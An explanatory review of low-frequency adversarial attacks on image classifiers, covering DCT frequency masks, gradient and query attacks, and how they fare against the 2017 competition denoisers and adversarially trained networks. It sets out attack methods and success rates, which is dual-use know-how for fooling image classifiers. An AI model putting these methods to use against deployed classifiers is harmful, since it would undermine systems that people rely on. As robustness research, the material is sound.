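# Low-frequency attacks on adversarially trained and denoising image classifiers

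## Image frequencies, attack settings and the defenses under test

A low-frequency attack adds a smooth, slowly varying pattern to an image to make a classifier mislabel it. It is a type of adversarial attack, which adds a small, deliberately computed change, called a perturbation, to an image that the classifier labels correctly. If the attack works, the classifier returns a wrong label while a person still sees the original object. Most attacks produce perturbations that look like fine grain, and many defenses try to remove that grain before classifying the image.

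*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) reported that attackers who can only send images to a model and read its outputs need fewer queries if they use smooth perturbations. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) reported that such perturbations get past the top defenses from a 2017 competition.

### Perturbations and budgets

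In this section, $x$ is an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, $y$ is its correct label and $\delta$ is the perturbation. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label to $x+\delta$. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the label the attacker picked in advance, which is much harder on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

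The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$, as measured by a norm, because without a limit the attacker could replace the image with another picture. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 16/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps. The $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, so the attacker can change some values more by changing others less. Guo and colleagues count an untargeted attack as successful once the mean squared change falls below 0.001. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, that threshold corresponds to an $L_2$ norm of 12.27, or a typical change of about 8/255 per value.

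Neither norm depends on where in the image the changes sit, so shuffling the pixels of a smooth perturbation into grain changes how it looks but leaves both norms the same. Perturbations with the same budget can therefore differ in how visible they are. At 16/255, Sharma and colleagues found their smoother perturbations plainly visible and the unrestricted ones imperceptible.

An attacker who can compute the gradient of the classifier's loss $J$ (a number that grows as the answer gets worse) has a direct way to spend the budget. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$, which moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and clip back into the budget after each:

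$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^{t},y))\right)$$

Started from a random point inside the budget, this procedure goes by the name of projected gradient descent, or PGD.

### The discrete cosine transform

To say what "smooth" means, the field borrows a tool from JPEG compression. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image as a sum of cosine waves, from slow to fast. Along a line of $d$ pixels, numbered $p = 0$ to $d-1$, the wave of frequency $k$ has the values

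$$w_k(p) = s_k\cos\frac{(2p+1)k\pi}{2d}$$

with $s_0=\sqrt{1/d}$ and $s_k=\sqrt{2/d}$ for every other $k$. For one color channel $X$ of $d$ by $d$ pixels, the coefficient for vertical frequency $k$ and horizontal frequency $l$ weights every pixel by the two waves and adds up the results:

$$V_{k,l} = \sum_{p,q} w_k(p)\,X_{p,q}\,w_l(q)$$

The inverse transform (IDCT) recovers the pixels exactly. The transform also preserves $L_2$ length, so the fraction of a perturbation's squared length at low frequencies is meaningful.

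A single row of four pixels is enough to show the mechanics. Take a slow perturbation (+4, +4, −4, −4) and a fast one (+4, −4, +4, −4), in brightness steps. Both have an $L_\infty$ norm of 4 and an $L_2$ norm of 8. Their coefficients are:

| Perturbation | $V_0$ | $V_1$ | $V_2$ | $V_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: +4, +4, −4, −4 | 0 | 7.39 | 0 | −3.06 |
| Fast: +4, −4, +4, −4 | 0 | 3.06 | 0 | 7.39 |

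Keeping $V_0$ and $V_1$ and setting the other two to zero preserves 85% of the slow perturbation's squared length and 15% of the fast one's. After the inverse transform, the slow row is (4.83, 2.00, −2.00, −4.83), which exceeds the $L_\infty$ budget of 4. An attacker with this budget has to clip again, which restores a little of the fast component.

In two dimensions, the low-frequency coefficients occupy the top-left corner of the grid. Keeping the top-left $n$ by $n$ coefficients of a perturbation and zeroing the rest confines it to a low-frequency subspace. If $n$ is an eighth of the side length, a perturbation to a 224 by 224 image keeps 28 by 28 coefficients in each of the three color channels, so the attacker searches 2,352 dimensions instead of 150,528, or 64 times fewer.

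The rule that keeps some coefficients and drops others is a frequency mask:

$$\mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta)=\mathrm{IDCT}(\mathrm{Mask}(\mathrm{DCT}(\delta)))$$

Sharma and colleagues used images 299 pixels wide and masks of $n$ = 256, 128, 64 and 32, which keep about 73%, 18%, 4.6% and 1.1% of the coefficients. Besides the low-frequency mask, they built three others that keep the same number of coefficients from the high band, from the middle band or at random. Matching the sizes let them test whether low-frequency attacks do well because low frequencies are special or merely because any smaller space is easier to search, two explanations that earlier work had not separated.

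### What the attacker can see

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the architecture and the training data. NIST's definition also includes adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with the defense in mind. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, and gray-box cases cover the range in between.

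Sharma and colleagues call an attack "grey-box" when they compute the perturbation with full access to a network, then feed the result to the same network with a cleaning step placed in front. The attack does not take the cleaning step into account, so a high success rate means that the perturbation passed through the step without being designed to.

The literature uses "black-box" for two kinds of attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and applies it unchanged to the target model, without querying it. In a query attack, the attacker sends trial images to the target and learns from its outputs. Sharma and colleagues use "black-box" to mean transfer attacks, while Guo and colleagues mostly mean query attacks.

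Query attacks divide again by what comes back. If the target returns its scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient. The natural evolution strategies attack (NES) adds $m$ random noise patterns $\eta_i$, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, to the current image $z$, reads off the loss $\ell$ for each and averages the patterns with the losses as weights:

$$\nabla \approx \frac{1}{m\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(z+\eta_i)\,\eta_i$$

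If the target returns only its chosen label, the attacker needs a decision-based method such as the boundary attack. This attack starts from a noise image that the classifier already gets wrong and works back toward the original. In each round, the attacker adds random noise, steps closer to the original, and keeps the new image only if the label is still wrong. In the low-frequency version of both attacks, the attacker draws the random noise from the low-frequency subspace instead of from all pixels. For the boundary attack, Guo and colleagues also fixed the size of the noise step, which cuts the queries per round from two to one, and used a search procedure to choose the frequency cut-off for each image. Because of these changes, not all of that attack's saving in queries is due to the low-frequency noise.

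The query advantage is the number of queries the full-space attack needs divided by the number its low-frequency version needs, at equal budget and success rate. On an undefended ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, Guo and colleagues report medians of 4,020 and 1,128 queries for the boundary attack, an advantage of 3.6. For targeted NES the medians are 22,389 and 12,444, an advantage of 1.8. The NES medians leave out failed runs, and the full-space version failed more often (5.3% of images against 1.4%), so 1.8 is probably a little low. With a tighter $L_2$ target, and averages instead of medians, the boundary attack took 14,217 queries in full space and 2,926 in low frequencies, a ratio of 4.9, so ratios from different papers are comparable only if the budget and statistic match.

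### The four competition defenses

The defenses that Sharma and colleagues tested come from a Google Brain contest at the 2017 NeurIPS conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Attack programs received an image and an $L_\infty$ budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255, and could not query the defenses. The organizers then ran all 107 defenses on the images that 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks produced from 5,000 secret originals. Sharma and colleagues label the top four defenses D1 to D4.

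| Defense | Team | Step before the classifier | Correct, all attacks | Correct, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | TSAIL | trained denoiser | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| D2 | iyswim | random resizing and padding | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| D3 | Anil Thomas | shear, shift, zoom, rotation | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| D4 | erko | median smoothing | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Baseline | organizers | none | 77.3% | 1.9% |

A defense can score above 90% in the second-to-last column and still fail against a strong attack, because the score averages over many weak ones. The last column shows that, for each of the four defenses, at least one entrant found perturbations that brought accuracy below 30%.

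D1 is the most elaborate. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained a conventional denoiser, a network that predicts the adversarial noise and subtracts it, and scored it by how closely the output matched the clean image pixel by pixel. Against perturbations computed on the bare classifier at 16/255, it cut the average pixel error from 0.044 to 0.016, and accuracy stayed at about 14%. The small remainder grew from layer to layer inside the classifier until, near the output, it was almost as large as with no cleaning at all. They therefore changed the training target. The new denoiser minimizes

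$$L = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\rVert_1$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $\hat{x}$ the denoised one and $f_l$ the classifier's own response at a late layer $l$. With the last convolutional layer as the target, accuracy on the same attacks rose to 67%. For the competition they trained one such denoiser for each of four networks and averaged the four outputs.

D1 is a denoiser but not a smoothing filter. Liao and colleagues found more pixel-level noise in images from a close variant of D1 than in the attacked images, so part of its effect comes from adding a perturbation that counteracts the attack. The frequencies it corrects depend on the attacks in its training set. In their published experiments, the training attacks were one-step and multi-step gradient attacks with no restriction on frequency.

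D2 randomly resizes and pads the input image. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarge a 299-pixel image to a random side length of up to 330 pixels, then pad it with zeros to 331 at a random position, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. They reasoned that iterative attacks overfit to the exact network they were computed on, so slightly rearranging the pixels should break them. Their tests support this for attacks that ignore the randomization. A strong iterative attack reduced an ordinary Inception-v3 network to 0% accuracy, and the random steps restored it to 96.9%. The random steps helped less against one-step attacks, raising accuracy only from 33.0% to 52.4% at a perturbation budget of 10/255. Xie and colleagues therefore put the random steps in front of an adversarially trained network and averaged its outputs over 30 random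 patterns.

D3, by Anil Thomas and Oguz Elibol, follows a similar idea with shears, shifts, zooms and rotations. D4, by Yerkebulan Berdibekov, is the simplest. It applies a 2×2 median filter to the image and averages the outputs of several adversarially trained networks. In Berdibekov's tests, which Kurakin and colleagues include, the filter helped only when combined with adversarial training and made almost no difference with ordinarily trained networks.

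According to Sharma and colleagues, all four winning entries included the same network, an Inception-ResNet-v2 with ensemble adversarial training, which was also the organizers' baseline. For their experiments, they placed each of the four cleaning steps in front of that network. Any difference between the resulting defenses, D1 to D4, therefore comes from the cleaning step, but these defenses are not the full competition entries.

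### Ensemble and PGD adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a classifier on attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the goal as a nested problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left(\max_{\delta\in S} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right)$$

The inner problem is to find the worst perturbation in the allowed set $S$, and the outer problem is to adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower the resulting loss. The two kinds of adversarial training differ in how thoroughly they search for that perturbation.

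Adversarial training with a single gradient step takes little compute, but *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network trained this way can learn to make the one-step attack weak instead of becoming robust. The network's loss surface curves sharply around each image, so the gradient there doesn't give a useful attack direction. One such network misclassified 26.6% of images under the one-step attack, but 64.8% when the attack made a small random move away from the image before taking the step.

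Tramèr and colleagues' remedy is to add one-step perturbations to half the images in each training batch, rotating the source of these perturbations between the network being trained and a few fixed networks trained beforehand. Training cannot weaken the fixed networks' attacks, because those networks do not change. For Inception-ResNet-v2, the worst error under transferred attacks fell from 44.4% to 27.0%. They acknowledge that the network remains vulnerable to multi-step white-box attacks.

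In PGD adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues attack the current network on every batch, taking many gradient steps from a random start. This searches harder for adversarial examples but takes more computation. When they restarted the search 100,000 times around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients will do much better than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD is robust to all such attacks within the budget. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images, kept 46% accuracy against a strong white-box attack. NIST now lists this kind of adversarial training among three classes of defense that have proved resilient.

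For low-frequency attacks the difference matters because every low-frequency perturbation within the budget is already a member of $S$. If $F$ is the low-frequency subspace, then

$$\max_{\delta\in S\cap F} J \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in S} J$$

and a network with a low worst-case loss over $S$ has nothing extra to fear from $F$. Ensemble adversarial training supports no such inference, because it samples $S$ only at the points where one-step attacks happen to land. Sharma and colleagues suggest that those points may rarely be low-frequency ones.

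Image size complicates the comparison between the ensemble-trained networks, which classify ImageNet photographs, and those of Mądry and colleagues, which classify small images. A whole CIFAR-10 channel has 32 by 32 coefficients, the same number that the smallest ImageNet mask above retains. A difference between the networks could therefore come from the training or from the small images having too few frequencies to divide into separate bands.

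### The two questions

Low-frequency attacks may get past defenses that clean the input, from D1 to D4 up to today's diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and regenerate it with a generative model. In the four-pixel rows, averaging each pixel with its right-hand neighbor turns the fast pattern into zeros but the slow one into +4, 0, −4. Guo and colleagues expected denoising steps in general to preserve slow waves for this reason. RBC Borealis, the laboratory behind the 2019 experiments, similarly argues that standard searches return almost only high-frequency perturbations, so defenses built to counter those may be vulnerable to the rest. Kurakin and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, noting that ordinary perturbations, once blurred, often show sizable low-frequency components, and that people may just notice the fast ones more. A denoiser trained on ordinary attacks would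 then have been trained on some slow waves too.

The other question is whether low-frequency attacks still need fewer queries after adversarial training. PGD training exposes a network to low-frequency perturbations throughout, so the advantage might shrink or vanish. But the inequality above limits only how high the loss can go, not how many queries it takes to find a damaging direction. If training removes most of the network's sensitivity to high frequencies but less of its sensitivity to low ones, random low-frequency noise would be more likely to find such a direction, and the advantage could even grow.

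## Gradient attacks limited to one frequency band, tested on the 2017 competition defenses

Sharma and colleagues confined a strong gradient attack to one frequency band at a time. They ran it against an ordinary network, a network with ensemble adversarial training, and that second network behind each of the four competition cleaning steps. Only the band changes within each comparison, so a difference in the attack's success shows which frequencies matter.

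### Keeping a gradient attack inside a band

The attacker adjusts a perturbation $\delta$ but adds only its masked version to the image. Each step therefore follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\delta\, J(x+\mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta),\,y)$$

The DCT preserves length and the mask either keeps a coefficient or zeroes it, so FreqMask is an orthogonal projection, given by a symmetric matrix $P$ with $P^2=P$. By the chain rule, the gradient above equals $P\,\nabla_x J(x+P\delta,\,y)$, so the attacker computes the ordinary gradient at the current image and deletes the unwanted frequencies. Taking the sign of the result puts some of them back, because a pattern of plus and minus signs has sharp edges. Sharma and colleagues therefore apply the mask during the optimization and again to the finished perturbation.

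Suppose the loss gradient along a row of four pixels is (5, −1, 1, −5) and each pixel can change by at most 4 brightness steps. The unrestricted sign step is (+4, −4, +4, −4), the fast pattern. Keeping only the two slowest waves turns the gradient into (3.91, 1.62, −1.62, −3.91), whose sign step is the slow pattern (+4, +4, −4, −4). The attacker then applies the final mask, clips the result to the budget, and adds (4, 2, −2, −4) to the pixels. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, the fast pattern would raise it by 48 and this final low-frequency change would raise it by 36.

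The mask weakens the attack here, as it always would on a linear loss, because the unrestricted sign step is then the best perturbation within the budget. A low-frequency mask can help only if the gradient at the image poorly predicts the loss further away, or if something removes the high-frequency component before the image reaches the classifier. In this example, averaging neighboring pixels would remove it.

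The underlying attack is the momentum iterative method, the top attack in the 2017 competition. It replaces the current gradient with a running total of past ones,

$$g^{t+1}=\mu\,g^{t}+\frac{\nabla_\delta J}{\lVert\nabla_\delta J\rVert_1},\qquad \delta^{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\left(\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1})\right)$$

where $\mu$ sets how quickly old gradients fade. The running total makes the attack less likely to settle on a perturbation that works only on the network it started from.

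Sharma and colleagues used 1,000 images from the competition's development kit. Untargeted attacks had a budget of 16/255 and took either 1 step or 10. Targeted attacks had 32/255 and 10 steps. The researchers repeated each attack with all four masks at all four sizes. At $n$ = 128 out of 299, where every mask keeps about 18% of the coefficients, the masks select these bands:

| Mask | Coefficients kept at $n$ = 128 |
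|---|---|
| Low | both frequencies below 128 |
| Middle | the higher of the two frequencies between about 191 and 230 |
| High | the higher of the two frequencies above about 270 |
| Random | everything in 29 randomly chosen rows and 29 columns, averaged over three draws |

The "middle" band begins almost two-thirds of the way up the frequency scale, and none of the three fixed masks covers the range from 128 to 191. The masks can therefore separate low frequencies from high ones, but they cannot be used to find the frequency at which an attack stops working.

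### Low frequencies or a smaller search

When the attacker had full access to the target network, the low-frequency mask gave the following success rates at $n$ = 128. One target, NasNet, is a normally trained network that was among the most accurate of its time. The other is the Inception-ResNet-v2 with ensemble adversarial training that all four competition winners used.

| Attack | Ensemble-trained, unrestricted | Ensemble-trained, low | NasNet, unrestricted | NasNet, low |
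|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 1 step | 11% | 43% | 49% | 42% |
| Untargeted, 10 steps | 96% | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| Targeted, 10 steps | 42% | 56% | 64% | 64% |

With 1,000 images, sampling error is at most about three percentage points either way, so the gains of 32 and 14 points on the ensemble-trained network are too large to be sampling error, and the two-point loss at 10 untargeted steps is small enough to ignore. The mask never helped on NasNet. At one step, the low-frequency attack did about equally well on the ensemble-trained network (43%) and NasNet (42%), but adversarial training had cut the unrestricted attack's success rate from 49% to 11%.

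The low mask beat the three control masks (middle, high and random) in every setting, and Sharma and colleagues found clear improvements over the unrestricted attack only when the mask preserved low frequencies. The gains therefore cannot be explained by a smaller space being easier to search, since the control masks would then have helped about as much. The random mask is the most informative comparison because it keeps about 18% of the low-frequency coefficients, scattered among the others, and this was not enough to produce clear improvements. Two other ways of smoothing the perturbation, a Gaussian blur and shrinking and re-enlarging it, gave the same pattern as the low mask, so the result does not depend on the DCT.

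The controls do not explain why low frequencies work better on this network. Sharma and colleagues propose that adversarial training removed vulnerabilities mostly outside the low-frequency subspace. They leave open whether robustness to low-frequency perturbations is intrinsically hard to learn or whether the attacks used in training rarely contained low frequencies.

The one-step result may have another explanation. Training on one-step attacks can make a network's gradient misleading, and ensemble adversarial training only partly fixes this. Tramèr and colleagues found that a one-step attack produced 17% of the loss that an iterative attack did on an ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2, 8% after training on the network's own one-step attacks, and 14% after ensemble training. If the misleading part of the gradient is mostly high-frequency, a low-frequency mask would remove it and leave a better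 attack direction. The mask would then be correcting a bad gradient rather than finding a region that training had left undefended.

The 10-step results fit this reading. The unrestricted attacker can use every low-frequency perturbation within the budget, so whenever the low-frequency attack does better in a white-box test, the unrestricted search must have failed to find a better perturbation that was available to it. With 10 steps, this almost never happened in untargeted attacks, and the mask's advantage disappeared, but 10 steps were too few for targeted attacks, where the mask still helped. Sharma and colleagues describe low-frequency perturbations as more "iteration efficient", and the white-box data support no stronger claim than that.

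### Through the four cleaning steps

In the grey-box test, Sharma and colleagues computed perturbations on the ensemble-trained network and sent them through each of the four cleaning steps. This was realistic in 2017, because Tramèr and colleagues had published their network after the competition's first round, and most of the top defenses put their own cleaning step in front of it. An entrant could download the network but could not see the cleaning steps. All the low-frequency attacks below use $n$ = 128.

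| Cleaning step | 1 step, unrestricted | 1 step, low | 10 steps, unrestricted | 10 steps, low | Targeted, unrestricted | Targeted, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 43% | 96% | 94% | 42% | 56% |
| D1, trained denoiser | 7.8% | 44% | 33% | 94% | 0% | 56% |
| D2, resizing and padding | 6.9% | 29% | 38% | 77% | 0.1% | 6.1% |
| D3, shear, shift, zoom, rotation | 8.6% | 30% | 41% | 75% | 0% | 4.7% |
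| D4, median smoothing | 29% | 38% | 46% | 91% | 0% | 33% |

D1, the denoiser that won the competition, changed the success rates of low-frequency attacks by no more than one percentage point in any of the three settings, including the targeted one. But it was a strong defense against unrestricted attacks, cutting the success rate of 10-step attacks from 96% to 33% and that of targeted attacks from 42% to 0%.

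Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that ordinary perturbations may already contain sizable low-frequency components. Liao and colleagues trained their competition denoisers on 14 kinds of attack, most of them iterative attacks on several networks at once, all at 16/255. Whatever low-frequency components those attacks contained, training on them did not enable the denoisers to correct perturbations made only of low frequencies. Liao and colleagues had expected a limit of this kind, writing that a denoiser's ability depends on how representative its training attacks are. They proposed training the denoiser against a second network that generates new attacks as it learns.

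Sharma and colleagues go further and conclude that the cleaning steps don't protect against low-frequency perturbations, even targeted ones. Their results support this for D1 and nearly support it for D4 in the untargeted case, but not for D2 and D3, which move pixels around at random. D2 and D3 reduced the untargeted success rate from 94% to 77% and 75%, and the targeted rate from 56% to about 5%. Shifting or resizing an image moves a low-frequency pattern relative to the object without erasing it, and a targeted perturbation probably has to fit the object more exactly than one that only has to cause a misclassification.

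In the one-step column, D4's median smoothing made the unrestricted attack stronger, raising its success from 11% to 29%. The same happened, to a smaller degree, with one-step perturbations from every other source network in the study. Smoothing may reduce the classifier's accuracy somewhat on any image, but the largest increases came from perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks. The high-frequency components of those one-step gradients probably don't help the attack, so filtering them out improves it. This is further evidence that part of the mask's one-step gain comes from correcting a poor gradient.

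The 10-step result is harder to attribute to poor gradients, because the unrestricted attack succeeds on 96% of images when there is no cleaning step. D1 still blocks about two-thirds of those successes. The low-frequency attack succeeds on 94% of images without a cleaning step, and D1 does not reduce its success rate. At least for D1, then, low-frequency perturbations survive a cleaning step that removes the effect of most unrestricted ones.

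### Perturbations computed on other networks

For the transfer tests, Sharma and colleagues computed perturbations on four sources: an ordinary Inception-v3, a group of three ordinary networks, an adversarially trained Inception-v3, and a group of three adversarially trained networks. The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks of 10 steps, with the unrestricted attack before the arrow and the low-frequency attack after it. The last column gives the average success rate across the four cleaning steps.

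| Source | NasNet | Ensemble-trained network | Same network behind D1 to D4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 30% → 27% | 9% → 18% | 10% → 18% |
| Three ordinary networks | 70% → 65% | 18% → 46% | 21% → 45% |
| One adversarially trained network | 8% → 39% | 8% → 37% | 7% → 36% |
| Three adversarially trained networks | 19% → 62% | 13% → 60% | 13% → 57% |

The average success rate over the 20 pairings of a source with a defended target rises from 13% to 39%. With a single step, it rises from 8% to 22%. The largest increase is against D1, where the success rate of perturbations from the three adversarially trained networks rises from 5.8% to 60%. Some of the lowest rates reflect almost no effect, since Tramèr and colleagues' network already misclassified 2.1% of the competition's clean images.

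The mask slightly lowered attack success when the source and target networks were all cleanly trained, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that it does not help in that case. However, when the perturbations came from adversarially trained networks, the mask raised success against the same cleanly trained target, NasNet, from 19% to 62%.

Misleading gradients from the source network would also explain this. Tramèr and colleagues found that one-step perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks were weaker even against undefended networks. An ordinary Inception-v4 misclassified 39.2% of images perturbed using an ordinary Inception-v3, and 31.1% of those perturbed using an adversarially trained Inception-v3. The rows with ordinary sources are therefore better evidence about the defenses, because nothing had distorted the gradients there. In those rows, the mask still raised the success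 rate from 9% to 18% and from 18% to 46%.

Sharma and colleagues sum up their results by describing defended networks as roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones. They measure this with a relative difference,

$$\frac{\text{success on the defended target}-\text{success on NasNet}}{\text{success on NasNet}}$$

For perturbations from adversarially trained sources, the low-frequency figure lies between 0 and −0.1, which fits the description. For ordinarily trained sources at 10 steps, it is mostly about −0.3, compared with −0.7 for unrestricted attacks. Ensemble adversarial training therefore kept a good part of its benefit against low-frequency perturbations from ordinarily trained networks. The comparison also can't separate the effect of training from that of architecture, because the undefended target is NasNet and the defended one is an Inception-ResNet-v2.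 An ordinarily trained Inception-ResNet-v2 would have been a fairer baseline.

Targeted transfer failed with or without the mask. The unrestricted attack's success rate never exceeded 0.2% on a defended target, and the low-frequency attack averaged 1.6% and reached 5.4% at best.

### Why the mask failed on CIFAR-10

Sharma and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 against Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network, with a budget of 8/255 and 10 steps of ordinary PGD. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so $n$ = 32 means no mask. They computed perturbations on the target network, on a second PGD-trained network and on an ordinarily trained one.

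| Kept dimension $n$ | Share of coefficients kept | White-box | Transfer from a PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100% | 54.6% | 38.1% |
| 24 | 56% | 48.1% | 33.1% |
| 16 | 25% | 46.4% | 28.8% |
| 8 | 6% | 37.0% | 25.4% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 26.5% | 20.0% |

Here every reduction in $n$ weakened the attack. Perturbations from the ordinarily trained network succeeded on 14.4% of images at every size except the smallest, where the rate was 14.0%. Those rates contain almost no information about frequency, because the target gets 12.9% of clean images wrong and the transferred attacks add only about 1.5 points. (The table evidently counts those clean errors as successes, since 54.6% is close to the error rate that Mądry and colleagues reported under attack.)

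Sharma and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 result to image size. Relative to the object in the picture, the whole CIFAR-10 spectrum is already as low as the band kept by the smallest ImageNet mask, so a mask can only remove directions useful to the attack. They conclude that low-frequency perturbations are a problem only for large natural images.

But the CIFAR-10 target also had PGD adversarial training, which may leave no neglected band for a mask to exploit.

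The white-box column would look the same under either explanation. Once the unrestricted attack is close to the worst perturbation in the budget, a mask can only weaken it, whatever the image size. PGD appears to be that close on networks of this type. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, attacked a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with a method that uses no gradients and estimates the slope of the loss from random trial perturbations. It succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. The mask didn't help on the full-size ImageNet networks at 10 untargeted steps either, leaving NasNet at 98% and taking the ensemble-trained network from 96% to 94%, so small images are not needed to explain why it failed in the white-box test.

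Transfer attacks are more informative, because an unrestricted perturbation that is nearly optimal for its source network may not be optimal for another. The mask raised the transfer success rate from 13% to 60% between adversarially trained ImageNet networks, but the smallest mask lowered it from 38.1% to 20.0% between PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks. Poor gradients left by one-step training would explain this difference if they largely caused the ImageNet gain, since the gain should then vanish for PGD-trained networks. The difference could also arise simply because small images have too few frequencies.

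The table gives one reason to think that frequency matters even in images as small as CIFAR-10's. At $n$ = 4, the attacker controls 48 of 3,072 dimensions (1.6%) and still causes a third of the additional errors that the full attack causes (13.6 points out of 41.7). At $n$ = 8, with 6% of the dimensions, the attacker causes 58% of them. The lowest frequencies do damage far out of proportion to their number, but without control masks on CIFAR-10, we can't tell how well an equally small high-frequency or random set would do. Fourier sensitivity maps, which record a network's errors under noise at each frequency, measure the effect of frequency more directly.

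The training explanation looks stronger. Large images are not needed for the white-box result, and they are not sufficient for a gain, since the mask did not help white-box attacks on NasNet or attacks transferred to it from ordinary networks. Settling the question would require testing a PGD-trained ImageNet network or an ensemble-trained CIFAR-10 network, and Sharma and colleagues tested neither.

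### Whether robustness depended on high-frequency attacks

Sharma and colleagues infer from the ImageNet results that the defenses' robustness relied on the assumption that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency. If this fully explained their robustness, attacks without a frequency limit should fail against these defenses, at least when they produce the usual high-frequency perturbations.

They do not fail when the attacker computes the gradient on the system under attack. Ten steps of a white-box attack with no frequency restriction fooled the ensemble-trained network on 96% of images, so the network had little robustness of any kind for low-frequency perturbations to undermine. Tramèr and colleagues designed the training method to resist transferred attacks and had already acknowledged this weakness.

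The D1 denoiser fails just as easily. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) treated the denoiser and the classifier behind it as one network and attacked it using ordinary PGD with no frequency limit. This is possible because the denoiser is a deterministic neural network with usable gradients throughout. At 4/255, a quarter of the competition's largest budget, accuracy fell to 0%, and targeted attacks succeeded every time. Uesato and colleagues also reduced accuracy to 0% at 2/255. In their replication, the denoiser had kept 75% accuracy at that budget against perturbations computed on the classifier alone.

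Attacking random resizing, the cleaning step in D2, requires a small adjustment because each run uses a different pattern. Uesato and colleagues drew a new random pattern for every gradient step, so that the attack raised the average loss over all patterns, and accuracy fell to 1% at 2/255. Accuracy had been 36% in the strongest test by the defense's designers, which attacked an average of 21 fixed patterns. Both studies tested the cleaning idea without Tramèr and colleagues' network behind it, so their figures do not carry over exactly to D1 and D2 as Sharma and colleagues built them.

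These defenses, then, relied mainly on the attacker ignoring the cleaning step. Liao and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their "white-box" tests were oblivious attacks, in which the attacker is unaware of the defense. Athalye and Carlini object that resisting such attacks is of little use. Carlini had helped define the category only to show that some defenses fail even against an extremely weak attacker, and in practice a serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place.

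The frequency result is still informative in that weaker setting, which was also the competition's. An attacker who ignores D1 gets 33% success with unrestricted perturbations and 94% with low-frequency ones, because D1 could remove high-frequency noise but not low-frequency perturbations. This shows how an attacker can succeed without knowing about the denoiser, but one who knows about it doesn't need a frequency mask.

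It is also possible that the successful end-to-end attacks contained a lot of low-frequency content, because a gradient computed through a denoiser favors whatever the denoiser lets through. Neither Athalye and Carlini nor Uesato and colleagues report the frequencies of their perturbations. Their results show that an attacker need not choose low frequencies deliberately, but not that high-frequency perturbations alone would have been enough.

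### Visible changes at the competition budget

Sharma and colleagues also found low-frequency perturbations easier to see than unrestricted ones with the same $L_\infty$ bound. At 16/255, the changes were perceptible for every mask with $n$ of 128 or less, which includes the attacks behind all the ImageNet success rates above ($n$ = 128). Unrestricted perturbations were imperceptible even at 32/255. They judged visibility from example images, in which the low-frequency perturbations appear as smooth blotches but leave the object recognizable.

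The competition limited only the largest change to any pixel, so it allowed visible perturbations. Whether they are a fair test depends on the attacker. Someone trying to get an image past an automated filter may not care if it looks blotchy, but someone who must also fool a person would need a smaller budget for low-frequency perturbations than for high-frequency ones. RBC Borealis treats the visibility of these perturbations as an argument against the norm itself, because researchers commonly assume that every perturbation within a small $L_\infty$ budget is invisible. Sharma and colleagues add that if the aim is robustness to invisible changes only, a classifier that relies on an image's low frequencies might achieve it without the extra computation of adversarial training.

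Low-frequency perturbations are easier to see than high-frequency ones of the same size, so equal budgets were not equally demanding. The low-frequency attack got past the D1 denoiser with changes a person can see, while Athalye and Carlini defeated the same defense with changes a quarter as large. On ImageNet, Sharma and colleagues tested no budget below 16/255, so their experiments don't show how much of the 94% would remain if the low-frequency perturbations had to be as hard to see as high-frequency ones.

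## Transfer attacks that smooth the perturbation

An attacker can also keep a perturbation smooth without a frequency mask, by blurring the gradient before each step or changing the loss to favor smooth perturbations. Several groups tried these methods in 2018 and 2019, hoping that the perturbations would transfer to networks they had no access to.

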